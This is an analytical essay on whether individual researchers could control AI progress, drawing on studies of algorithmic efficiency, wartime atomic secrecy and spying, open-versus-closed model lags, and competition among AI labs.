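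In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas had reduced the compute that language models need. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements cut compute by a factor of less than 2. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer itself, cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

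Much of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Before Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which read text one piece at a time and keep a running memory. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9× at an easy target for predicting text to 29× at a harder one. If the trend continues, an early Transformer's advantage would reach 352× at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

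Another gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data, and it gave too little to data. A DeepMind team corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues put the correction at 3.7×, and everything else they counted at 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×. Because gains multiply, the fair way to divide up the credit is with logarithms:

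log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Two changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain. Both were worth much less at small scale, and developers got most of the benefit by using far more compute, so the figure is weaker evidence for the importance of brilliant individuals than it may seem.

The estimate relies on a large extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations and extended the results to about 10²². Epoch AI's Ho, who led the 2024 study, thinks scale probably does matter but objects to extrapolating so far. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by a quarter in either direction, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain. They also used a basic LSTM and left out later versions. If nobody had invented the Transformer, people would presumably have kept improving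 the alternatives, so the figures don't show where AI would be without it.

### Many small improvements

Better data may matter more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public model designs and public collections of training text, using one of each from every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At the largest scale they tested, newer data was worth 12× and newer designs 3.7×.

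Patel and Han found that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so newer designs generally helped even with older data, and vice versa. But their combined figure of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15× over six years, well short of the 44× you get by multiplying 12 by 3.7. They also warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, and that many design changes mattered because they made very large training runs possible.

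Much of this data work is closer to Ord's "grind" than to insight. Someone tries a new filter, trains a model on the remaining data, and checks whether it scores better. That takes skill, but a lab can divide the work among many people.

A public contest shows something similar for model design. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, using the same data and eight chips. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), found that entrants had cut the compute required about thirtyfold. He measured the size of each step in the contest's larger division, where most records beat the previous one by only a modest factor. Some of the tricks probably wouldn't work on bigger models.

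### How fast are the gains?

Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress vary enormously. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models within Meta's Llama families and assumes progress is the same at every scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated range |
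|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction from experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | – |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) |
| Gundlach | Speed contest, spread over 2019–2026 | 1.6× | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Two Llama families | 4–5× | 1–10× (95%) |
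| MIRI | Cheapest models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | – |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The low figures come mostly from small experiments, which miss gains that appear only at scale. The highest figure measures catching up with existing models, which is easier than reaching the same level first. For example, a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, but only after someone has paid to train the large one. The data are also sparse. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that, taken literally, this implies an efficiency gain of 5¹² times a year, or more than 200 million times.

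At 10× a year, efficiency would have improved a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Ho doubts that new designs alone could explain that, because the two models don't look different enough.

### What separates the best models from the rest?

Efficiency isn't the same as progress at the frontier, where developers can also just use more compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They modelled each model's score y on a broad knowledge test, adjusted for guessing, as:

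ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term accounts for methods that spread across the whole field, and the developer term for whatever one company does better than others. In this model, ten times more compute would raise a score from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

The best model at the start of the data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent. The best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent and used about 5,000 times the compute. That is 3.7 powers of ten, so compute contributed 3.7 × 0.79, or 2.9 units on the left-hand side of the formula. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developers' own methods 0.3. The actual rise was only 2.5, less than compute's contribution alone, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than the rest of the formula predicted.

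Expertise mattered more for smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same score. A talented group may therefore affect how much compute a given capability requires more than how good the best model is.

Some of the compute figures are outside estimates, although Mertens and colleagues get similar results without them. A more serious limitation is that nearly every recent language model uses the Transformer. Comparing these models can't show how much the Transformer itself contributed, just as comparing two uranium bombs couldn't show the value of discovering fission. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

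Compute looks less dominant in an experiment on AI help with consulting, data analysis and management tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) attributes about 56 per cent of the reduction in working time to compute and 44 per cent to better algorithms. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, and he thinks the reason is probably better data.

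### How much can one insight change?

If gains depend on scale, an AI researcher with a good idea is in a weaker position than Frisch and Peierls, who could make their case for a bomb in 1940 with a calculation. The researcher may need a large training run to find out whether the idea works at all, and has to persuade someone to provide the compute. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a method could look useless in a small test but prove very valuable in a large one.

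If gains come from many small improvements, losing any one contributor should set a lab back only slightly. The data and contest results suggest this, though mostly for small models.

The case for individual insight is strongest if a few ideas like the Transformer account for most of the gains. Sutskever expects ideas to matter more from now on, and describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the years from 2026 as another age of research (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He has a stake in being right because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and can't easily outspend the largest labs.

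Reasoning models are some evidence for his view. Ho and a colleague estimate that the early ones raised scores on some science and maths tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and within months DeepSeek had roughly matched the breakthrough while using less training compute.

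## How much does open publication weaken an expert group's hold?

DeepSeek could follow OpenAI's first reasoning model so quickly partly because other companies had already published most of the methods it needed. Researchers who publish an idea lose control over who uses it. If they keep it secret, they can make everyone who needs it wait until somebody else works it out.

Control over publication may explain some of the wartime physicists' influence. But they had less control than the bomb's reputation for secrecy suggests. Scientists published many of the early discoveries, and the physicists who wanted secrecy had to persuade their colleagues to agree.

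### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, told few people, and transferred his patent application to the British Navy. Ord says he did this to keep the idea secret. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard for the AI research institute MIRI, is less sure. MIRI's *New report*, which summarises her study, says that he may have wanted to bring the idea to the military's attention, and that the patent achieved neither aim.

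Otto Hahn published his discovery of fission almost immediately, although the Nazi government worried him. In the previous six years, only Leo Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a chain reaction. Szilard guessed that Enrico Fermi in New York or Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris might now think of it too, and he planned to ask both men to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all had the idea independently within about a week of each other.

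Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish, but Joliot-Curie's team refused. Its articles appeared in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April 1939, and the second showed that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a secret project straight afterwards.

MIRI says Joliot-Curie's publication caused several world powers to start weapons programmes. The publication probably affected the timing, but if three physicists had the same idea within a week, others would soon have had it too. Szilard would have needed every one of them to stay silent, when some scientists wanted credit for their work and Niels Bohr objected to scientific secrecy on principle.

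Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite could work in a reactor and another physicist, Louis Turner, to withhold an article on the idea of a plutonium bomb. Fermi later said that secrecy "was not started by generals, was not started by security officers", but by physicists, and mainly by Szilard. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes Fermi when discussing whether governments should classify AI research.

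Silence kept the plutonium idea from some countries much longer than from others. The Americans had worked out the theory by May 1940. German physicists worked it out about two months later, in July, and the British early in 1941, but Soviet physicists learned of it only from spies in 1943, nearly three years after the Americans.

Publication might not have helped the Soviet physicists much, though, because a published result is of little use to people who don't yet know what they need it for. In 1940 an American team published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and other scientists protested because they saw how useful the paper could be to a bomb programme. Ord finds that Soviet physicists used the paper only three years later, after spies had told them why plutonium mattered. The Soviet physicists had themselves published good data on graphite in 1940,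 but the Germans had given up on the material and apparently never noticed.

The silence in the journals also alerted Soviet scientists, who realised that the United States must be working on a bomb when well-known physicists and chemists stopped publishing. Ord dates this to 1940. In the best-known case, in early 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through American journals for new work on fission, found none, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme.

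### Spies and an official report

Soviet spies supplied much of what the journals left out. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's MAUD report, so the Soviet government had it about as early as the American scientists did. The physicist Klaus Fuchs was probably the source of the 1943 tip about natural uranium reactors and of the news that they would make plutonium. In the autumn of 1945 Fuchs and a Los Alamos machinist, David Greenglass, passed on detailed information about the implosion bomb. One Soviet source put the total material at about 10,000 typed pages.

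A common estimate is that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes, on whom Ord relies, says two, mainly because spies revealed the plutonium route in March 1943. The Soviets would otherwise have learned of it in August 1945, when the Americans made it public. On this view, much of the spies' contribution was to get the Soviets information before the American government published it.

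Some historians think the saving was smaller. Stolen designs couldn't relieve the Soviet shortage of uranium. The head of the Soviet programme, Igor Kurchatov, said that uranium captured in Germany brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Lavrenti Beria, the security chief who oversaw the project after the war, also distrusted the intelligence, showed it to few scientists and had them check it. Nobody can know how fast the programme would have gone without spies, but if the uranium supply limited the programme's speed, some of the time saved on design would have been spent waiting for material.

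On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States released the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. General Groves had commissioned it because he knew that the scientists would soon leave and talk. The report made clear what they could discuss, so that the government could prosecute anyone who revealed more. It described how to separate uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, but left out implosion.

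The first printing of the Smyth Report mentioned reactor poisoning, the problem that had shut down the first big reactor at Hanford. The second printing left the sentence out, but this backfired. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and concluded from the omission that the problem was important.

Ord predicts that key AI ideas would leak as fast as atomic bomb secrets reached the Soviets, after a delay of roughly two months to two years. He admits that the Soviets had unusual advantages, including an existing spy network and many sympathetic communists to recruit. His range is a reasonable guess, but it is based on one successful spying effort and doesn't include the time needed to build something with the ideas.

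### What happens when science closes

The bomb is only one case, but two groups of economists have used the world wars to measure more generally what happens when scientists lose access to each other's work.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived late and conferences excluded scientists from the other side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian counterparts. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) collected papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. They estimate that the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent after 1914. Citations to the enemy's prewar work didn't fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists hadn't seen the new papers, not that they were refusing to cite the enemy.

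They then compared fields within countries. American biochemists had relied on top research from abroad, while American biologists had relied more on research done at home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Losing access to the very best work did the most harm. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. In absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the other half.

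Iaria and colleagues checked whether other wartime disruptions to science explained the result. It held when they left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons. They also found that scientists who depended on foreign research didn't die at a higher rate than others.

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied the roughly 11,200 American patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. Officials chose the more important inventions, so he couldn't simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones. But the government lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. He compared these two groups, measuring each against other patents of the same type and year.

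Among companies without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference came mostly from citations by inventions filed three or four years later, and then faded. Secrecy seems to have deprived these fields of several years of follow-on work without suppressing the ideas permanently. It also worked as intended, since new technical words in the titles of secret patents became markedly more common in other writing only after the secrecy orders ended. Gross gives "radar" and "fission" as examples in a shorter summary of the research.

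He found no detectable loss for companies that did have wartime research contracts. This may be because they could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. Similarly, staff at a closed AI lab can build on each other's results, while outsiders can't.

Both studies found that outsiders do less when they can't see the best work. If AI developers stopped publishing, researchers elsewhere would probably fall behind, and their own staff would become harder to replace. But neither study measured whether secrecy gave scientists more influence over their employers, and Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most stayed secret after 1945.

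### What AI developers publish

Companies published many of the basic methods behind today's language models. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer and a "mixture of experts" design, in which a large model uses only some of its parameters on each piece of text. The same year, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. In 2022 Google researchers reported that large models solve more problems if they write out the intermediate steps. A team building a language model today can start from these methods even if the inventors object.

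OpenAI became much less open with GPT-4 in 2023. Its technical report left out the model's size, design, training data and compute, and cited competition and safety as reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was also holding back generative AI papers for six months if it considered them strategically important.

DeepSeek discloses a lot about how it trains its models. Its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 gives the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the chip time for the final training run. A month later, DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model, R1, and a paper on the training method. The paper also describes two approaches that didn't work, which can save other teams a good deal of money. But DeepSeek didn't publish the training data, so nobody can repeat the work exactly.

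Similarly, Epoch AI's table of models lists training compute for many open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but for few closed ones. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative".

The best-known measure of disclosure is a yearly index from Stanford and other institutions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points, such as what they reveal about training data. The average was 40, which Stanford University (2025) called a significant decline from the year before. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers changed some questions, made others harder and added companies they hadn't scored before. The average in the first edition, in 2023, was 37, so scores haven't fallen steadily.

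The index is also a poor guide to how much outsiders can learn about building a model. DeepSeek scored 32, below Anthropic's 46, Google's 41 and OpenAI's 35, according to the news site Aigazine. Yet anyone can download the weights and training method of R1, the model it was scored on. DeepSeek lost points in other areas, such as environmental impact. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists it among ten companies that disclosed nothing important on that subject, which includes energy and water use. Such information helps regulators but doesn't help a rival train a better model. IBM, which scored highest with 95, doesn't compete at the frontier.

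### Ideas, weights and know-how

A competent team can learn from a published idea what to try, but it still has to collect data, write the software and pay for the compute, and it may fail to get the method working. A paper on the Transformer is limited in the same way as the Smyth Report, which helped other countries choose a route to the bomb but didn't give them a reactor.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use the model without training it themselves, and the developer can't take the weights back. But the weights don't show how to make a better model. They don't include a list of the training data or of the experiments that failed.

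Developers keep much of that know-how to themselves, including how they filter data, which promising methods stop working in large models, and how they keep a training run going when some of its thousands of chips break. Some of it may never have been written down, and staff who change employers take part of it with them.

If the researchers at every closed lab agreed to stop work, other people would still have the models they had downloaded, and anyone could still use the published methods. The agreement would slow progress only to the extent that progress depends on know-how that nobody outside those labs has. Turner and Fermi were in a stronger position in 1940, because almost nobody outside their circle had a working substitute for what they withheld.

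### How far behind are the open models?

The delay before open-weight models match closed ones gives a rough idea of how much that know-how is worth. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (May 2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The lag is the time since a closed model first did as well as the best open one does now. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so by this measure Kimi was at least five months behind. But Epoch's range for Kimi runs from 148 to 159, which is wide enough to change the estimated lag.

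Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so the open models look further behind by this measure than by the four-month figure.

Other estimates vary with the test:

- An earlier estimate from Epoch AI put the average lag at three months.
- On a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months.
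- *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Some of that may be because outside companies that host the open models run them badly.
- *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 arrived only four months after a preview of OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it didn't fully catch up.

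A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

### Four months and four years

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the American test. That gap and the figure for AI measure different things, so although the AI figure is about a twelfth as long, it doesn't follow that AI secrets last a twelfth as long as bomb secrets did.

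The Soviet figure of four years is the time one country took to reach a fixed goal. The Soviets spent much of that time finding uranium and building plants in a country devastated by war. They already had detailed designs in 1945, so most of the four years doesn't measure how long the Americans kept the design secret. The AI figure is an average across developers who can already train large models. The models they are chasing keep improving, so a developer could stay four months behind indefinitely.

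The AI figure also depends on when companies release their models. If a closed lab uses a model internally for several months before releasing it, its real lead is longer than the gap between release dates. Open developers may also train on a closed model's answers, which is cheaper than working out how to produce equally good answers themselves. The lag might then grow if closed labs stopped releasing models, because open developers would have less to copy.

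The 1949 test gave the bomb to only one more country, the Soviet Union. When a company publishes a model's weights, people all over the world can have it the same day. For someone who wants to prevent misuse, almost anyone being able to run a model after four months could be worse than one rival government having a bomb after four years.

The four-month figure shows that, at least on public tests, others soon matched the best labs' scores despite what those labs kept to themselves in early 2026. It doesn't show how quickly the others would have moved if nobody had been ahead of them.

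### Would secrecy give AI researchers more power?

The difference from the 1940s may be shrinking, because frontier AI companies disclose less about training than they did in 2020 and some developers known for open weights now keep important models closed. Epoch AI's table lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from 2026, as available only through the companies' own services. Epoch's estimate of the lag has also risen from three months to four, but the difference is too small and the method too rough to show a trend.

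If this continues, know-how inside the labs will matter more. Evidence from the world wars suggests that good researchers outside the labs would suffer most, so a lab that lost its best people would find fewer outsiders able to replace them.

But the Transformer paper and the weights of R1 will remain available even if developers withhold new work. Developers who want secrecy also face the problem Szilard had with Joliot-Curie, since one capable group that keeps publishing can undo much of what the others achieve by staying silent. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the maker of GLM, all released strong open-weight models in late 2025 or 2026. Even a closed product shows that something can be done. Once OpenAI had released a reasoning model, other companies knew the approach was worth funding, much as Flyorov could infer an American bomb programme from the lack of fission papers in journals.

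Governments could try to enforce secrecy. Mark and Scher discuss classifying AI research in the United States the way the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research. They think this would be sound policy but expect trouble in court, because American judges presume that such bans are unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think published weights would probably get less constitutional protection than the algorithms behind them, so Congress might find it easier to stop an American company from releasing a model than to stop a scientist from explaining how it works, though neither rule would bind a Chinese developer.

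More secrecy wouldn't necessarily give researchers more say. In early 1940 Szilard, Fermi and Turner could decide for themselves whether to publish, because no government or employer yet controlled their results. At a closed AI lab the company usually makes that decision. A researcher who knows something valuable may be able to ask for more money or threaten to leave, but can't normally keep a result from the employer who paid for it.

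## What changes when many companies compete instead of one state project?

An AI researcher who can't withhold a result from an employer can still quit and join a competitor. The wartime physicists couldn't do that without leaving the country, because the United States had only one bomb project. If they had all stopped work, no other American team would have carried on, whereas researchers who stop work at one AI company delay a result only until another company reaches it.

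### Several methods under one budget

Competition within the Manhattan Project was between methods. In May 1942, five ways of making bomb material looked about equally promising. James Conant, who helped oversee American war research, warned that dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously", as Lenfle (2011) recounts in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*. That October, scientists in Chicago told General Groves that their estimate of how much material a bomb needed was right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests. He said that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money.

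Until mid-1944 the project's leaders treated the methods as rivals. By then the uranium plants were producing far too little for a gun-design bomb. Tests had also shown that the gun design wouldn't work with plutonium, which left the project with no bomb design for the plutonium it would soon have. Oppenheimer responded by reorganising Los Alamos around implosion in two weeks.

Oppenheimer had also suggested using thermal diffusion to help the uranium plants by doing the first part of the enrichment. Thermal diffusion separates uranium in tall columns with one hot wall and one cold wall, because the lighter uranium-235 drifts towards the heat. The Army's project had passed over this method, which couldn't enrich uranium all the way to bomb grade, but the physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental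 plant.

The three plants at Oak Ridge ended up working in sequence. The figures in the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* show how the share of uranium-235 rose from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium:

| Plant | Method | Uranium-235 after this stage |
|---|---|---|
| S-50 | Thermal diffusion | up to 0.9% |
| K-25 | Pumping gas through barriers | 1.1%, later 7% and then 23% |
| Y-12 | Magnets | up to 90% |

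At first S-50 sent its material straight to Y-12. According to the K-25 History Center's *POWER HOUSE AREA / S-50*, that stopped in April 1945, when K-25 reached 1.1 per cent enrichment and began taking all of S-50's output. Ord says combining the methods greatly improved efficiency, because each worked best at a different level of enrichment. S-50 accounted for only about 1 per cent of the project's cost.

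One organisation owned all three plants, so an Army engineer, Kenneth Nichols, could set a single feed schedule for them (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). An AI company that wanted to combine its method with a competitor's would have to buy, copy or rediscover the competitor's method. But the method Groves borrowed in 1944 came from a separate Navy team, and he couldn't have borrowed it if someone had shut that team down to avoid duplication. This suggests that the main advantage of a state project was access to everyone's results, which doesn't require putting everyone on one team.

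AI companies do repeat each other's work. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on 5 February 2026, and Google released one two weeks later. Epoch AI scores the three models at 156.2, 155.0 and 154.6 on its Epoch Capabilities Index. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so each company had paid to develop a model of roughly the same ability.

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied parallel projects, in which several teams work on the same problem. They found that the benefit of each extra attempt fell quickly after three or four. One of them, Richard Nelson, argued that parallel work isn't duplication if the designs differ. By that standard, AI companies duplicate more than the Manhattan Project did, because nearly all of them train the same kind of model, the Transformer.

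### An illustration with five teams

Duplication does make the work less dependent on any one team. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Five equally good teams work independently towards the same result. Each has a constant chance of success of 1/30 per month, so any one of them would take 30 months on average. To get the expected wait for the first success, add up the monthly chances and divide one by the total:

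expected wait = 1 / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

Here r is one team's chance of success per month, which is 1/30. With five teams the total is 5/30, so the expected wait for the first success is 6 months. If one team quits and the problem loses a fifth of the world's experts on it, the total falls to 4/30 and the expected wait rises to 7.5 months, about six weeks longer.

The delay can be longer if the teams are unequal. If one team supplies half the total chance, losing it doubles the wait from 6 months to 12. In general, losing a team that supplies a share s of the total multiplies the wait by 1 / (1 − s). If there is only one project, losing it leaves no chance of success until somebody builds another.

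The teams also have to be independent for this to work. If all five use the same method, and it has an even chance of being a dead end, they will all fail half the time, and a sixth team using that method wouldn't help. With five unrelated methods, each with the same odds, all five teams would fail only one time in 32. Similarly, five companies that buy their chips from one manufacturer will all slow down if it stops delivering.

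Teams that copy each other are also less independent than they look. If the other four had been learning from the team that quit, each one's monthly chance of success might drop from 1/30 to 1/60. The average wait would be 15 months instead of 7.5. But if the members of the team that quit joined the other teams, the wait might hardly change.

The least realistic assumption is that a team's chance of finishing in any given period stays constant, so that nobody ever gets closer to finishing. In practice, one team may be a month away and the next four months away, so losing the first would delay the result by three months. For AI, the most useful evidence is therefore how far the leading company is ahead of the next one.

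### How long does a lead last?

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and Epoch AI found that they kept it for a median of about seven weeks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, competition has become much fiercer, and improvements at the top now come faster but in smaller steps.

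The seven-week figure overstates how often the leading company changed, because Epoch counts every change of leading model, and OpenAI often overtook its own. In Epoch's later table, which uses data from September 2026, only nine of the 17 changes put a different company on top. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ever led, and OpenAI led for about 80 per cent of the time, including three unbroken spells of six or seven months each.

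The time a rival took to beat a particular model is a better guide to what would happen if one company stopped. This table gives that time for seven OpenAI models, using Epoch's scores and release dates.

| OpenAI model | First rival model with a higher score | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 352 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 |
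| o1 (December 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 98 |
| o3 (April 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 216 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 126 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 47 |

Since GPT-4, a rival has usually needed three to four months to catch up with the leading model. The o3 figure is the main exception, but it would have been under three months if xAI's Grok 4, which came within 0.2 points of o3, had scored slightly higher. The last figure could easily have been longer, because Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point and was slightly behind it in an earlier edition of the index.

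Rivals also copied the type of model quickly. Within six months of OpenAI's first reasoning models, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had their own.

If OpenAI had closed the day after one of these releases, another developer would probably have released an equally good model within about half a year, and often sooner. The next advance could have been delayed longer, since rivals would have had no new OpenAI model to learn from or beat. Still, a few months is short compared with the year or more by which Ord thinks some individuals may have delayed or sped up the bomb.

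### People who change employers

Some of this speed may come from staff taking what they know to another company. Since 1872 California law has voided most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor after they leave, and since 2024 the ban has also covered contracts signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California. Departing staff remember which experiments failed, even though they aren't allowed to take documents or trade secrets.

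*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that computer workers in Silicon Valley changed employers more often than those in similar clusters outside California. The same pattern held in the computer industry elsewhere in the state. This fits the explanation that workers move more freely because California doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements, though the study couldn't rule out other causes. Employers elsewhere have more control over where their staff go next. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain.

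Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 left around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic. OpenAI went on to build GPT-4, which led other models for almost a year until one from Anthropic beat it. The departures gave the field another strong competitor and don't seem to have crippled OpenAI, although nobody knows what it would have built if the group had stayed.

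New companies take longer than existing labs to have an effect. xAI started in 2023 with researchers from Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, and took a little over two years to match o3. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025. Its best model in Epoch's table, from July 2026, scores about the same as GPT-5, which was then 11 months old. So if a lab's researchers left to found a company, existing labs would probably fill the gap well before the new company did.

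Being able to move between labs gives individual researchers bargaining power, as the pay offers of recent years suggest. But it weakens any group of researchers that wants to slow the field down, because a lab can hire replacements from its competitors, and members who change their minds can resume the work at another lab.

### Are there really that many competitors?

The case for resilience depends on having several teams that could take over if one closed, and only three companies led the index in more than two years. If the largest of them supplied 80 per cent of the chance of progress, losing it would make the expected wait five times as long. But a company that leads 80 per cent of the time doesn't necessarily supply 80 per cent of that chance. A company that always stayed two months ahead would lead all the time, even if its closure would set the field back by only about two months.

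Competing AI companies aren't independent of one another. Their models use the same basic design, many companies depend on the same chip suppliers, and their researchers have often worked together. A technical dead end or a shared belief could therefore stop all of them. If a discovery convinced researchers at OpenAI that the next step was too dangerous, their former colleagues at Anthropic and Google might well agree, and a researchers' strike could spread from one company to the others.

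Even if researchers at all the American labs stopped work together, other developers would remain. Epoch AI found that American companies had made every leading model since 2023, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind and never less than four. The Chinese labs would therefore be some months behind the point where the Americans stopped, and might take much longer to pass it. That delay would be substantial, but the American researchers would have to organise the stop across several companies, and the delay would be shorter if their employers replaced them.

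Competition also encourages secrecy, since a result is worth more to a company if its competitors don't have it. As the companies publish less and their methods diverge, losing any one of them could set the field back further.

Competition can produce haste too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which teams race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, extra teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Under this pressure, a researcher who asks for another month of testing has to justify giving a competitor a month's lead. The same pressure can give leverage to someone whose work the company needs before a release, because finding a replacement would take time. Competition seems to make it easier for a small group to speed the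 field up than to slow it down, because companies invest in what a competitor has shown to work but have little reason to follow one that holds back.

### The race with Germany

By the time the American bomb project became large, its race with Germany, its most important competitor, was largely imaginary. German physicists had started secret work in 1939, and refugees such as Szilard had good reason to fear what Hitler would do with a bomb. That fear helped them persuade the American government to act, and the government had no easy way to check what was happening in Germany. But Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, and more than 99 per cent of the American programme's wartime spending came after that.

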